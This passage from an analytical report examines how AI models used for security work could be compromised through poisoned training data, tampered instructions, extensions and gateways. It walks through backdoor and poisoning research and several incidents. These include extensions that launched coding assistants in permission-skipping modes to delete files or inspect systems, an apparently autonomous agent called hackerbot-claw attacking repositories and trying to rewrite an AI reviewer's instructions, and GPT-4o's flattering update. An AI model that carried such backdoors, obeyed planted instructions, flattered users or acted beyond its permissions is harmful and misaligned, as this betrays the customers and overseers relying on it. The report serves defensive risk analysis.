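Later training may mainly remove behaviour that it directly corrects, which would explain much of the disagreement. The backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted made a model comply with harmful requests, and their preference training taught it to refuse such requests. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same source, but their backdoor was a computer command, which had little to do with that data. Boisvert and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for completing its task, which an agent can do while leaking data.

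One result doesn't fit this explanation. Boisvert and colleagues retrained a compromised web agent on a clean version of the data they had poisoned, and the backdoor still worked every time. They had originally poisoned a quarter of that agent's samples and half of the tool-calling agents' samples, far more than an outsider could hope to place. Poisoning so much of the data may have made the backdoors unusually hard to remove.

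The results from Zhan and colleagues have a different weakness, because a developer who tested their backdoored 30-billion-weight model before use would probably have rejected it. It solved only 6.7% of a set of programming tasks, while the clean version solved 33.7%. The two smaller models showed no such drop. Each success rate also comes from 100 test cases, so a single case changes it by one percentage point.

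Later training on clean data also helps less if an attacker can poison more than one stage. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning small amounts of both the fine-tuning data and the preference data could succeed when poisoning either alone did not. Both attacks would then look harmless if each stage were tested separately.

For Merrow, the provider's later training could remove the exception if it includes correctly labelled attacks that contain the attacker's marker. An attacker would therefore choose a marker that rarely appears in anyone else's data.

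### What an attacker of a defensive model would still need

An attacker first has to get the poison into the training data, but most of these experiments skip that step. Souly et al. and Hu et al. added the poison themselves. Other researchers have studied separately how poison could get in. Carlini et al. (2023), cited by Souly et al., estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set. That is nearly three times the share of poisoned data that Hu et al. used. Graf et al. (2026), cited by Hu et al., found that poisoned content can get into realistic collections of web data.

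Boisvert and colleagues tested a way to poison fine-tuning data without access to the dataset. Developers sometimes let a strong model use websites and tools, record what it does and train a smaller model on the recordings. The researchers put hidden instructions in a simulated website, and the strong model followed some of them. Enough of the resulting recordings passed two automated quality checks to compromise the smaller model. It obeyed the same instructions 91.65% of the time, up from 41% before training. A defensive model that learns from customers' alerts could be exposed in a similar way, because intruders cause some of those alerts, but someone would also have to mislabel them.

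Poisoned data that gets in must then get past filters. Boisvert and colleagues ran their poisoned fine-tuning data through four guardrail models, which are AI models that flag unsafe content. None detected more than 8% of the directly poisoned samples. The one that detected the most also flagged 51.8% of the clean records from the simulated retailer, apparently because they contained addresses and card numbers. On the recordings from the simulated websites, one guardrail detected 69.3% of the poisoned samples without false alarms, but it still missed more than 225, the number at which the attack had begun to work.

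These were general-purpose guardrails, and a large developer may have better filters. A filter also doesn't have to be perfect, because the thresholds are sharp. In the tool-calling experiment, removing 20 of the 100 poisoned records would probably have cut the attack's success rate from 97% to about 1%. An attacker who knows roughly how much the filter removes can add more poison to compensate. Filtering the web is harder. Hu and colleagues wrote their most successful poison as ordinary prose, which gives a filter little to recognise. However, they added it to web text that had already been filtered, so they didn't test whether it would have passed those filters.

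An intruder can probably get a trigger to a defensive model more easily than to most other models. Merrow's model reads alerts about whatever an intruder does, so the intruder could put the trigger in the name of a file or an address they connect to. But Merrow's harness controls what the model sees, and it might shorten the alert or leave out the field that contains the trigger. A trigger can also reach a model and still usually fail. Of the two triggers that Hu and colleagues tested, one worked 92.7% of the time and the other 10.5%.

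Finally, the planted behaviour has to be useful to the attacker. Calling an alert harmless takes the same single word every time, so it is closer to the fixed behaviours in these experiments than most attacks on a defensive model would be. A poisoned code-review model would have to overlook a particular flaw in code it had never seen, or write a fix with a subtle hole in it. Hu and colleagues say they have not shown that poisoning can plant behaviour that adapts to context in this way.

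Even the simple behaviour may have to work many times in a row. If an intrusion causes 50 alerts and the backdoor independently hides each one with a probability of 97.13%, the chance that all 50 stay hidden is only about 23%, and Merrow needs to see just one. An agent that leaks data, by contrast, may need to do so only once.

It is also unclear whether these results hold for larger models. The largest model of known size in these experiments had 32 billion weights, and the largest that anyone pretrained with poison had 13 billion. Hu and colleagues expect the most advanced models to be at least as vulnerable, because attacks were more successful on larger models in all their experiments. But they tested only models with up to 4 billion weights, and developers of leading models may add stages of training that none of these teams reproduced.

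The attacker would also have to be patient. The cPGuard attacker went from a first probe to a false update in under eleven hours. Someone who poisons a web page has to wait for a developer to collect the page, train a model on it and release the model, and can't be sure that the intended victim will use that model.

### One source, several providers

Developers take much of their pretraining data from the same public sources, such as Wikipedia and popular code repositories. One poisoned source could therefore affect several providers' models, and a customer who switched providers to escape a backdoor might find it in the new model too. Boisvert and colleagues warn that a single compromised base model or data-collection process could spread backdoors to thousands of users. They base this warning on how concentrated the AI supply chain is, and they did not test it.

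Some results suggest that one set of poisoned documents could work on different models. In the gibberish experiments, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly depended on the size of the model or the amount of clean data. The attack by Hu and colleagues did not require the attacker to know how the developer would train the finished agent. SUNSPOT, by contrast, worked on only one product.

On the other hand, each provider filters its data and trains its models differently, and the persistence results show how much the outcome can depend on such choices. Suppose, for illustration, that three providers collect the same poisoned source and each independently has a 30% chance of ending up with a working backdoor. There is a 66% chance that at least one of them does, but less than a 3% chance that all three do. Providers with similar filters would be more likely to share the same outcome.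 Once the models are public, the attacker can try the trigger on each to find out which have the backdoor.

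## Tampered updates to a model and its software

An attacker who can change an AI product after its release can reach users much faster than one who poisons a web page and waits, perhaps for months, for a developer to train a model on it. The product's parts change often, and the changes usually reach users without anyone at the customer approving them. In the four best-documented cases since May 2025, people tampered with instructions or with ordinary software around a model. There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker altering the weights that a major provider was running.

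### What an update can change

Someone can change at least five parts of Merrow Freight's AI assistant separately. The first is the model's weights. The second is a set of add-on weights, often called an adapter, which the provider loads alongside the main ones to specialise the model for a customer or a task. The third is the standing instructions, such as "you review security alerts for a freight company", which come partly from the provider and partly from the customer. Coding assistants also read instruction files stored with the customer's source code. The fourth is the tool definitions, which are text describing what each tool does and what information it needs. An outside company that runs a tool may write its definition. The fifth is the client, the program on the user's own machine, which may be a code editor extension.

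| Part | Who can change it | When users get the change | Can a customer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider, or an intruder in its systems | Within hours or days if hosted; at the next download if not | Only from behaviour if hosted; by comparing hashes if downloaded |
| Add-on weights | The provider, or whoever trained or stores them | When the model next loads them | As for the main weights |
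| Standing instructions | The provider, the customer, or anyone who can edit an instruction file | At the next request or session | Yes for its own; usually not for the provider's |
| Tool definitions | Whoever runs the tool | When the harness next fetches them | Yes, if the harness keeps the old text and compares |
| Client or extension | Its maker, the marketplace, or anyone with a publishing key | At the next automatic update | Yes, by examining the files |

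The parts that are easiest to read are also the quickest to change. If the provider adds a line to its standing instructions, the change takes effect with the next request and leaves no file on Merrow's machines. Extensions take a little longer to change, but they often update without anyone clicking anything. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, updates itself and its editor extensions when a user launches it, according to an advisory in GitLab's database.

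The best-known evidence about tool definitions is an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, which hid instructions in a tool's description and got an AI assistant to hand over private files. The company also warned that a tool's owner could change the description after the user had approved it.

### Grok's standing instructions

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's standing instructions at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The change broke company policy and bypassed the usual review.

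xAI did not name the person. It did promise to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, which suggests an insider. The confirmed harm was a spate of unwanted public replies, and xAI reported no theft of data and no intrusion into anyone's systems.

People noticed quickly because the bot brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. An instruction to treat alerts from one internet address as harmless would spread just as fast but be much harder to notice. Merrow would see nothing odd until an intruder used that address, and might miss it even then.

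xAI also started publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub. Outsiders can now read them and spot a suspicious edit, but they can't confirm that the running bot uses the published text. Someone who can bypass the review might be able to bypass the publication too.

### Extensions that gave orders to AI assistants

Two months later, an attacker put a destructive prompt into the extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon's security bulletin says that the attacker got a GitHub token with excessive permissions through the extension's automated build set-up and used the token to add code to the extension's public repository. The release process included that code in version 1.84.0, which Amazon published on 17 July 2025. The code was meant to start the assistant on the user's machine, let it use its tools without asking permission, and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud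 resources.

Amazon said that a syntax error kept the code from running and that no customer's resources were affected. It replaced the version about a week after releasing it. A person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media, the news site that broke the story, that they could have done far more damage.

The extension's marketplace page showed nearly a million installations at the time, but that was a running total for all versions, not the number of people who received 1.84.0. Bots can also inflate download counts. The Eclipse Foundation runs Open VSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Its *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) says that a reported 35,800 downloads of some malicious extensions overstated the number of victims, because the attackers had used bots to make the extensions look popular.

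In February 2026 someone used the same marketplace to distribute two altered versions of the Trivy scanner's editor extension, 1.8.12 and 1.8.13. As with SolarWinds, the added code was not in the repository. *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, which van der Zee and Burckhardt wrote for the security company Socket, describes what the code did. When a developer opened a project, the code looked for AI coding assistants on the machine and started them in modes that skip most requests for permission. It instructed them to inspect the system, presenting the job as a legitimate forensic investigation, and could also instruct them to put their findings in a new GitHub repository.

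A scanner's extension used the assistants, which were unaltered and whose makers had done nothing wrong. An organisation can suffer this kind of attack through a product that contains no AI if its staff have assistants installed. The attacker also needs very little code, because the assistant chooses which files to read and which commands to run.

The technique is less predictable than a script. It works only if the developer has a suitable assistant and has logged in to it, and if the model complies with the request. The working share, as used for the earlier attacks, therefore depends partly on how the model responds. Socket's researchers found no public repositories containing stolen data, and nobody has confirmed any data loss through the extension. Their search is only moderate evidence that the attack failed, since it would miss private or deleted repositories.

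### hackerbot-claw

The false Trivy extension resulted from a wider series of attacks by a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent powered by Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026) traces its activity in *hackerbot-claw*, written for StepSecurity, a company that protects CI/CD pipelines. Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, the account targeted at least seven public repositories, including projects belonging to Microsoft and the monitoring company DataDog.

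GitHub lets outsiders propose changes to a project, and many projects test these proposals automatically. Trivy's pipeline was set to run this outside code with access to the project's secrets. On 28 February hackerbot-claw submitted a change to a routine set-up step, which made the pipeline download and run a script from the attacker's server at 03:28 UTC. Nineteen minutes later, someone used the stolen access token to write directly to Trivy's repository.

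The token was first used to post a joke on the project's front page, a message in internet slang saying that the bot had found an overpowered token and revoked it, and that the project was now safe. Sharma, citing Aqua Security's disclosure, reports that the stolen token was then used to make the repository private under a new name, delete years of releases and push the suspicious file to the extension's page on Open VSX. Nobody could have done this with a revoked token, so either the message was false or the published account leaves out another credential.

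It is also unclear how much of this an AI agent did on its own. Sharma treats the account as an autonomous bot. The evidence includes the account's description of its method, which lists 47 patterns of weakness, and its use of different techniques against different targets. It tried six times in 18 hours on one project, changing its approach between attempts. This evidence fits either an agent working alone or a person who directed one and wrote the account's description. Nobody has published the agent's own records, which would show who chose the targets.

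In different places, Sharma counts at least four, five, and at least six successes among the seven targets. The individual entries support fewer successes than some of the headlines suggest: three confirmed, including Trivy, and two likely, inferred mainly from steps that took minutes longer than they should have. In a sixth project, the attacker's command started, but an encoding error stopped it before it could download anything.

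In the remaining attack, hackerbot-claw tried to change an AI reviewer's standing instructions. The project used Claude Code to review proposed changes, and the reviewer read its instructions from a file in the repository called CLAUDE.md. The bot proposed replacing this file with instructions to alter the project's front page and post a false approval. Because of another unsafe setting, the reviewer loaded the proposed file instead of the project's own. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the attempt, refused and warned the maintainers. It did the same when the bot tried again with instructions disguised as ordinary review guidelines.

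Sharma calls this the only defence that held in the campaign. But the harness also barred the reviewer from changing files, so the main part of the attack would have failed even if the model had believed the instructions. The model resisted two attempts, which is little evidence of how it would respond to a better-written one. If somebody accepted such a change, every later session would load the attacker's text as the project's own policy.

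### Did the same attacker return in March?

Hartman's timeline of the TeamPCP campaign starts with the token theft of 28 February, so a reader would naturally attribute both the theft and the poisoning of Trivy's releases three weeks later to one group. Credentials that the maintainers had not yet revoked may also connect the two events.

A connection between credentials does not identify the people who used them, however. The operator of hackerbot-claw may have belonged to TeamPCP, or may have sold or given away what they stole. Someone else could have used the same unsafe setting before Aqua Security removed it. Sharma wrote in the first days of March, before the second attack, so could not compare the two. Nobody appears to have published evidence that settles the matter.

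hackerbot-claw vandalised a front page and advertised itself, while the March attacker forged old authors' names and dates to avoid notice. This difference is only weak evidence against a single group, because a group can change its methods once it understands what it has obtained. A shared server or cryptocurrency wallet would be stronger evidence of a link, as would a log showing that someone used a secret taken on 28 February to prepare the attack of 19 March.

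### A false Claude Code extension under the real name

On 29 October 2026, users of Cursor, an AI code editor owned by SpaceX, could download a backdoored version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor's *Security notice* gives the exposure window as about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, just over 11 hours.

The attack began at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other firms. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a shared data store. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy records of past sessions with Cursor's coding agents. According to Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026), the store was set up to supply those records for training models. Some records still contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized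 Claude Code Extension* explains that the attacker used these credentials to get into some of Cursor's business services and found more credentials there. One of the new credentials gave access to the cache from which Cursor's marketplace serves extensions.

Old training records contained secrets that gave the attacker a way to reach thousands of developers' computers. The attacker could only read the shared store, so they could not have poisoned the training data there.

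The attacker put altered copies of the extension into the cache under its genuine identifier. Cursor's marketplace normally takes extensions from Open VSX, and Phorion, the security company that analysed the malicious code, initially reported that the bad version was on Open VSX. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) added an objection to this from a researcher at another company, Manifold Security. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports Cursor's later finding that the attack compromised neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's own extension, so the objection appears to have been right. A developer who checked the publisher's name would have seen the right one, and even a perfectly secure release process at Anthropic would not have prevented the attack.

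The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's key for SSH, a standard system for remote login, and tried to open a connection through which the attacker could log in. It also sent the attacker details of the machine and the names of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys. It did not send their values, but the names would have helped the attacker identify which computers were worth attacking further. The SUNBURST and CCleaner malware also sent back information about each victim before the attackers decided whether to go further.

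The follow-up seems to have been limited, partly because of the attacker's mistakes. SSH had to be running for the attacker to log in, and the extension usually lacked the rights to turn it on. On Macs, a faulty check often made the code skip that step. Cursor concluded that the attacker could not have logged in to machines where SSH stayed off, but Phorion considered the backdoor ready to use where developers already had SSH turned on. Cursor got the attacker's server taken offline the same day, which closed the connection.

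Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) gives the number that most reports used, which is an upper limit on how many users were affected. Radar Digital explains that up to 5,000 users requested versions held in the compromised cache and may have received the altered files. Cursor has not published how many machines ran the code or whether the attacker logged in to any of them, so no theft from a developer's machine is confirmed. The thefts from Cursor's own systems are confirmed, and they exposed credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01% of its customers.

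Customers who investigated on the first day had incomplete information. The first notice named only version 2.1.313 and gave hashes for its Mac and Windows files. The revised notice, available in Japanese as Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, added version 2.1.312, moved the original Windows hash to that version, and gave different hashes for 2.1.313. A company that searched only for the first two hashes would have missed both files that Cursor now lists for 2.1.313. The notice's other test, a search for the attacker's SSH key, did not depend on the version.

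The attacker was still active when the marketplace came back. Network Security Magazine reports that Cursor detected the last malicious activity on 1 November, three days after it removed the extension. The attackers who compromised Trivy and Checkmarx had also remained active after the first response.

### A faulty update to the weights

The best measure of how far a change to a major model's weights can spread comes from a mistake by OpenAI rather than from any of these cases. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time, but it did not say how many used the new version before the company withdrew it.

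*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, describes two repairs. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. The restoration took about 24 hours and was complete within five days of the first release.

OpenAI's tests before release had not caught the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the model anyway. A provider that tested only a defensive model's average detection rate could miss a backdoor in the same way.

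Like the CrowdStrike outage, the accident is evidence only of how widely a faulty update can spread. A deliberate change might not be discovered as quickly, because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, where millions of people could notice it within days.

### Are altered weights the main danger?

The known cases of tampering involve standing instructions and extensions, although much of the concern about a shared defensive model is about its weights. In the October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI, intruders accessed unfinished weights belonging to a few customers, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a summary of the company's own bulletin. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, also mentions partly built models.

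Neither source reports that the intruders changed anything. Greig (2026) adds in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the intruders ran an unauthorised program on the company's development machines. An intruder who can do that may be able to alter a model in progress, but Fireworks described the result as a loss of customers' data. The attackers were after money, and stolen keys and access to models are easier to sell than a backdoor.

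A model's weights can be altered. In 2023, as a demonstration, Mithril Security edited GPT-J, a small model that anyone could download, so that it gave a false answer to a chosen question. The company then uploaded it to a public site under a name one letter away from that of its real maker. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard test. To do the same to a hosted model, however, an attacker would have to get into the provider's systems and replace a file that its staff watch.

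The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence that tampering with weights is rare than it looks, because people discovered the known cases through signs that altered weights might not produce. Grok's strange output was public, and researchers could read the code in the extensions. If outsiders would discover only 5% of quiet changes to a provider's weights, an illustrative figure, there would be a 77% chance that five such changes had all gone undiscovered. The four known cases elsewhere show that attackers have had easier options that work, but they don't establish that tampering with weights is rare.

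Those easier options can also do most of what altered weights could do. A thief doesn't need altered weights, since an extension can steal passwords directly. Even a spy who wants Merrow to overlook an intrusion could alter the harness instead, so that it changes "malicious" to "harmless" after the model answers. That would work every time, whereas the planted behaviours in the poisoning experiments often failed. But it would affect only customers who use that harness, and an engineer who suspected it could find the altered line. Altering the weights would suit an attacker who wanted to reach every customer of the model at once and needed the change to go unnoticed in such an inspection.

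## A breached, infiltrated or coerced AI provider

An attacker who wants to reach every customer of a hosted model needs some control over the company that runs it, or over a company whose software sits between the provider and its customers. The attacker can break in from outside, or work from inside as an employee or as a contractor who trains the model dishonestly. A government can also order or pressure the company to cooperate.

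Merrow Freight's hosted model reads security alerts and can isolate infected computers. Someone who breaches, infiltrates or coerces the provider might read those alerts, change the model's answers, steal passwords and keys, or withdraw the service. An intruder can reach whatever the stolen account can reach, and may lose that access once the provider notices. A dishonest person who helps train the model can choose some of its answers without seeing Merrow's data. A government could demand any of these four actions, and the provider's security team can't revoke its access as it could an intruder's.

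### What a gateway can do to the traffic

Merrow's connection to its provider is encrypted, so a stranger on the network can't read it, but Merrow's gateway has to decrypt the traffic to do its job. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on gateways for AI agents, explains that the customer's software opens an encrypted connection to the gateway, which decrypts the request and passes it to the provider over a second encrypted connection. The answer returns the same way. Every request, every answer and everything a tool receives or returns is therefore readable inside the gateway, and the customer's software can't tell the provider's answer from a substitute.

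Such products normally let customers change the traffic. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway to more than a hundred models. Its documentation page *Modify / Reject Incoming Requests* describes where customers can attach their own code to alter a request before the model receives it or an answer before the user does. An intruder who controlled Merrow's gateway could use the same places to change "malicious" to "harmless" whenever an alert mentioned a particular internet address. The change would still work if Merrow switched to another provider's model.

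For six days in July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM accidentally moved the standing instructions to a different part of requests that the coding assistant Claude Code sent through Amazon's model-hosting service. According to LiteLLM (2026), the answers remained correct, and the only symptoms were less reuse of stored text and higher bills. Customers who reported the problem were spending two to three times as much per day. An attacker's change could be harder to notice because it need not raise the bill.

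Some gateways also tamper deliberately. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues, who found malicious gateways in use that could manipulate an agent's tool commands or steal secrets. It also cites Luo and colleagues, who showed that a gateway can rewrite a model's harmless answer before the agent acts on it. For a coding agent, the rewritten answer may be a command that runs on the developer's machine.

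### LiteLLM in March: keys stolen through a scanner

Attackers used LiteLLM to reach its customers twice in 2026. Most customers run the program themselves, so both cases were ordinary corrupted releases, but the corrupted software handles traffic to AI providers.

The March compromise followed from the one at Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three causes in *Security Townhall Updates*: LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The company believes a compromised copy of Trivy ran during a security scan and gave the attackers those passwords.

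On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of ready-made Python code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they bypassed the normal release process and never changed the main source code. Customers who used the official Docker image were not affected, because it is built with fixed package versions.

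The malicious code searched for secrets such as cloud keys and database passwords and sent them to a lookalike address. In both versions, part of the code was in the file that runs the gateway server. Code there could also have read or rewritten the gateway's traffic, but LiteLLM reported only the theft of secrets.

Published accounts differ on how long users were exposed. LiteLLM says the files were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, until PyPI quarantined them. NHS Digital (2026), which issues security alerts to the English health service, puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM's advice to customers covers installations up to 16:00, so the 40-minute figure was a poor basis for deciding who was safe.

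The number of victims is also uncertain. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153 GB archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. A single stored password could put a domain in such an archive, so the figure is closer to a count of exposed organisations than of intrusions.

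Mercor, a confirmed victim of the wider campaign that began with Trivy, works with contractors on AI training and has Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers. Criminals published samples of its data, including videos of conversations between contractors and AI systems. Hartman reports no tampering with training data, but the breach affected a supplier shared by three major AI developers.

### LiteLLM in October: a genuine signature

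After March, LiteLLM isolated parts of its pipeline from each other and began signing its Docker images. These measures make a stolen publishing password less useful, but in October an attacker took over the release process, so LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version.

The company traced the attack to a mistake in May, when someone put a configuration file containing the master key to an internal agent system into a public repository. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that the company quickly removed the file and identified that the key needed to be cancelled, but never cancelled it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The system needed a token to propose code changes, but this one had far wider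 rights than that required.

The attacker used the owner's access to steal tokens from two more engineers, then tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this requirement the same week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could release a version. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the device requirement anyway, though with more risk of detection.

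| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Starting point | Compromised Trivy in the pipeline | Master key exposed in May |
| Method of publication | Direct upload with stolen passwords | LiteLLM's own release pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes or about 3 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Docker images | Official image unaffected | Malicious for 2 hours 34 minutes |

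The October malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. According to Help Net Security, it searched for the login files of several AI coding assistants and tried to copy stored credentials and model settings from the gateway's database. Researchers at Socket warned that the code shows what the attacker wanted but doesn't establish what they obtained. A second component could download more code later, which would have given the attacker continuing control of a machine, but the file meant to supply its instructions was empty when Socket checked it.

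Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports Wiz's estimate that the compromised version was downloaded about 49,000 times. Automated pipelines download the same package repeatedly, so the number of affected organisations must be lower. Socket says LiteLLM usually gets about 23 million downloads a week. At an even rate, that would be about 237,000 in the time that version was on PyPI. By this rough calculation, about four in five downloads were of other versions, presumably because many customers had pinned an older one.

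Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals sell such access or use it to run models at the victim's expense. In a few environments the attacker also listed users, roles and keys, which would help someone planning a deeper intrusion. Again, there is no report that the attacker altered the models' answers.

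### Stolen tokens and borrowed access

An attacker can also harm a provider's customers without sending them any code. Drift, a sales product from the US company Salesloft, puts an AI chat agent on customers' websites and connects it to their other business systems. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a credential that lets one online service act inside another on a customer's behalf. Salesloft reported that an intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025 and then took these tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

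*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) dates the resulting thefts to between 8 and 18 August. The attackers used the tokens to copy records from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which many companies use to manage sales and support. They then searched the records for passwords and cloud keys. Google's researchers estimate that more than 700 organisations may have been affected.

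The victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Proofpoint and Tenable. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, mostly because customers had pasted them into support requests. It replaced them all and found no misuse. Okta, which makes login software, reported that the attackers had also tried a token for its account but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses.

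The Drift theft exposed a great deal of data, but the tokens themselves gave no control over customers' computers or the security products those companies sell. An attacker could gain that control only by finding a working password in the stolen records and using it before someone changed it.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it initially limited to 12 technology and security companies to find and fix flaws in important software. The Sociable, citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access the same day through one of Anthropic's outside vendors. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking, and Anthropic found no evidence of a breach of its own systems.

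This was the mildest kind of failure for the companies in the programme, because the outsiders could query the model but nothing suggests that they could see other users' requests or change the answers others received. It put everyone else in danger, since a model that finds flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers. The case also shows that a provider's vendors can have access that an attacker would want. The risk is greater if a vendor can do more than use the model.

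Hugging Face, a site from which companies download models to run themselves, suffered a breach in July 2026. The breach alone does not show that anyone altered a hosted model. A company that had recorded a model's hash before July could check a fresh download against it, and copies it had already downloaded by then would be unaffected. A hash published on the same site would be weaker evidence, since someone able to replace the model might replace the hash too.

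### A dishonest trainer

A customer who hires a company to train a model usually tests the model before using it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such tests can be useless against a trainer determined to cheat. Their proof concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, as Merrow's model does with alerts.

The simplest version uses the same mathematics as code signing. Suppose an honest classifier h takes an alert x and returns "malicious" or "harmless". The dishonest trainer creates a private key, which they keep, and a public key, which they build into a new classifier h*:

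h*(x) = "harmless", if x contains a message and a valid signature for it

h*(x) = h(x), otherwise

The two classifiers can give different answers only when the input contains a valid signature. To find such an input, a tester would have to forge a signature without the private key. With a signature scheme of standard strength, a tester who made a billion blind guesses a second for a century would have about one chance in 10^20 of succeeding. Ordinary accuracy tests would give the same results for both classifiers, even if the tester had the honest one for comparison. Stealing the backdoored classifier, h*, would not help a rival attacker use the backdoor, because h* contains the public key but not the private one.

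This result applies to any classifier, provided the signature scheme is secure and the input has room for a signature, which might be 64 bytes long. It also assumes that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power and can only send inputs and see answers. Someone who could examine the program might notice the part that checks signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore prove a second result that holds even when the tester can read every weight and all the training data. It covers a narrow family of models that start with a large set of randomly chosen features and train only the final step. The dishonest trainer draws the "random" features from a distribution with a hidden pattern, then follows the normal training procedure exactly. Anyone who knows the pattern can change how the model classifies an input by altering the input slightly. To tell the tampered features from honest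 ones, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe has no efficient solution. A similar construction works for a simple neural network with one layer of random features.

### How far the theorem reaches

The second result doesn't cover today's language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts nearly all their weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to larger networks, but its proof relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too slow for a model of this size. So nobody has proved that a backdoor in a practical language model can stay hidden from an expert who has the weights, though nobody has a dependable method for finding one either.

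The first result is closer to Merrow's position. Merrow can only send alerts and read answers, which is the limit the proof assumes. A file name or log entry can hold a 64-byte signature, and random-looking strings are common in security logs. No amount of outside testing would then rule out a backdoor of this kind.

A dishonest provider might still be detected in practice. The proof covers only attempts to find the backdoor before anyone uses it. Once an intruder has used it, Merrow's records may contain the alert with the signature, and sending that alert again would produce the same wrong answer. A second provider's model might also have classified the alert correctly.

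The other reason concerns who is cheating. If the whole company is dishonest, it controls everything that could give it away, but a single infiltrator has colleagues who can read the weights, the training records and the software that runs the model. The first construction doesn't protect the infiltrator from them, and the second doesn't cover the models they work on. An infiltrator might do better to change the standing instructions, as someone did at xAI, or the software that delivers the answers. Either change would take effect at once and require no cryptography.

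The theorem also describes a deliberately engineered backdoor, and its guarantee does not extend to the backdoors that outsiders planted in the experiments by poisoning training data. A tester might find the triggers for those by chance.

### Kaspersky: fear of a foreign government

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from providing its antivirus and other security products to US customers. New sales had to stop by 20 July and updates by 29 September. The department argued that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to hand over customers' data, and that the software's deep access to customers' computers would let the company install malicious programs or withhold important updates.

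Kaspersky replied that the department had acted on the political climate and theoretical concerns instead of evaluating its products. The department's public case did rest mainly on what Kaspersky could do and what Russia could demand, not on a known malicious update. Kaspersky had offered to let an independent party check its products, but the department answered that no check could remove the company's exposure to the Russian government. A review of one version also wouldn't cover later updates.

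In September 2024, Kaspersky's program deleted itself from US customers' Windows computers and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus product, according to the technology news site BleepingComputer (2024). Kaspersky had arranged the transfer so that customers would still have protection after the ban, but many said they had received no clear warning. There is no reason to think the switch harmed them. But it settled part of the argument about capability by showing that a vendor could use its normal update channel to replace one highly privileged program with another without each customer's approval. A government able to direct that vendor could have made it install a different program.

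### Anthropic: fear of refusal

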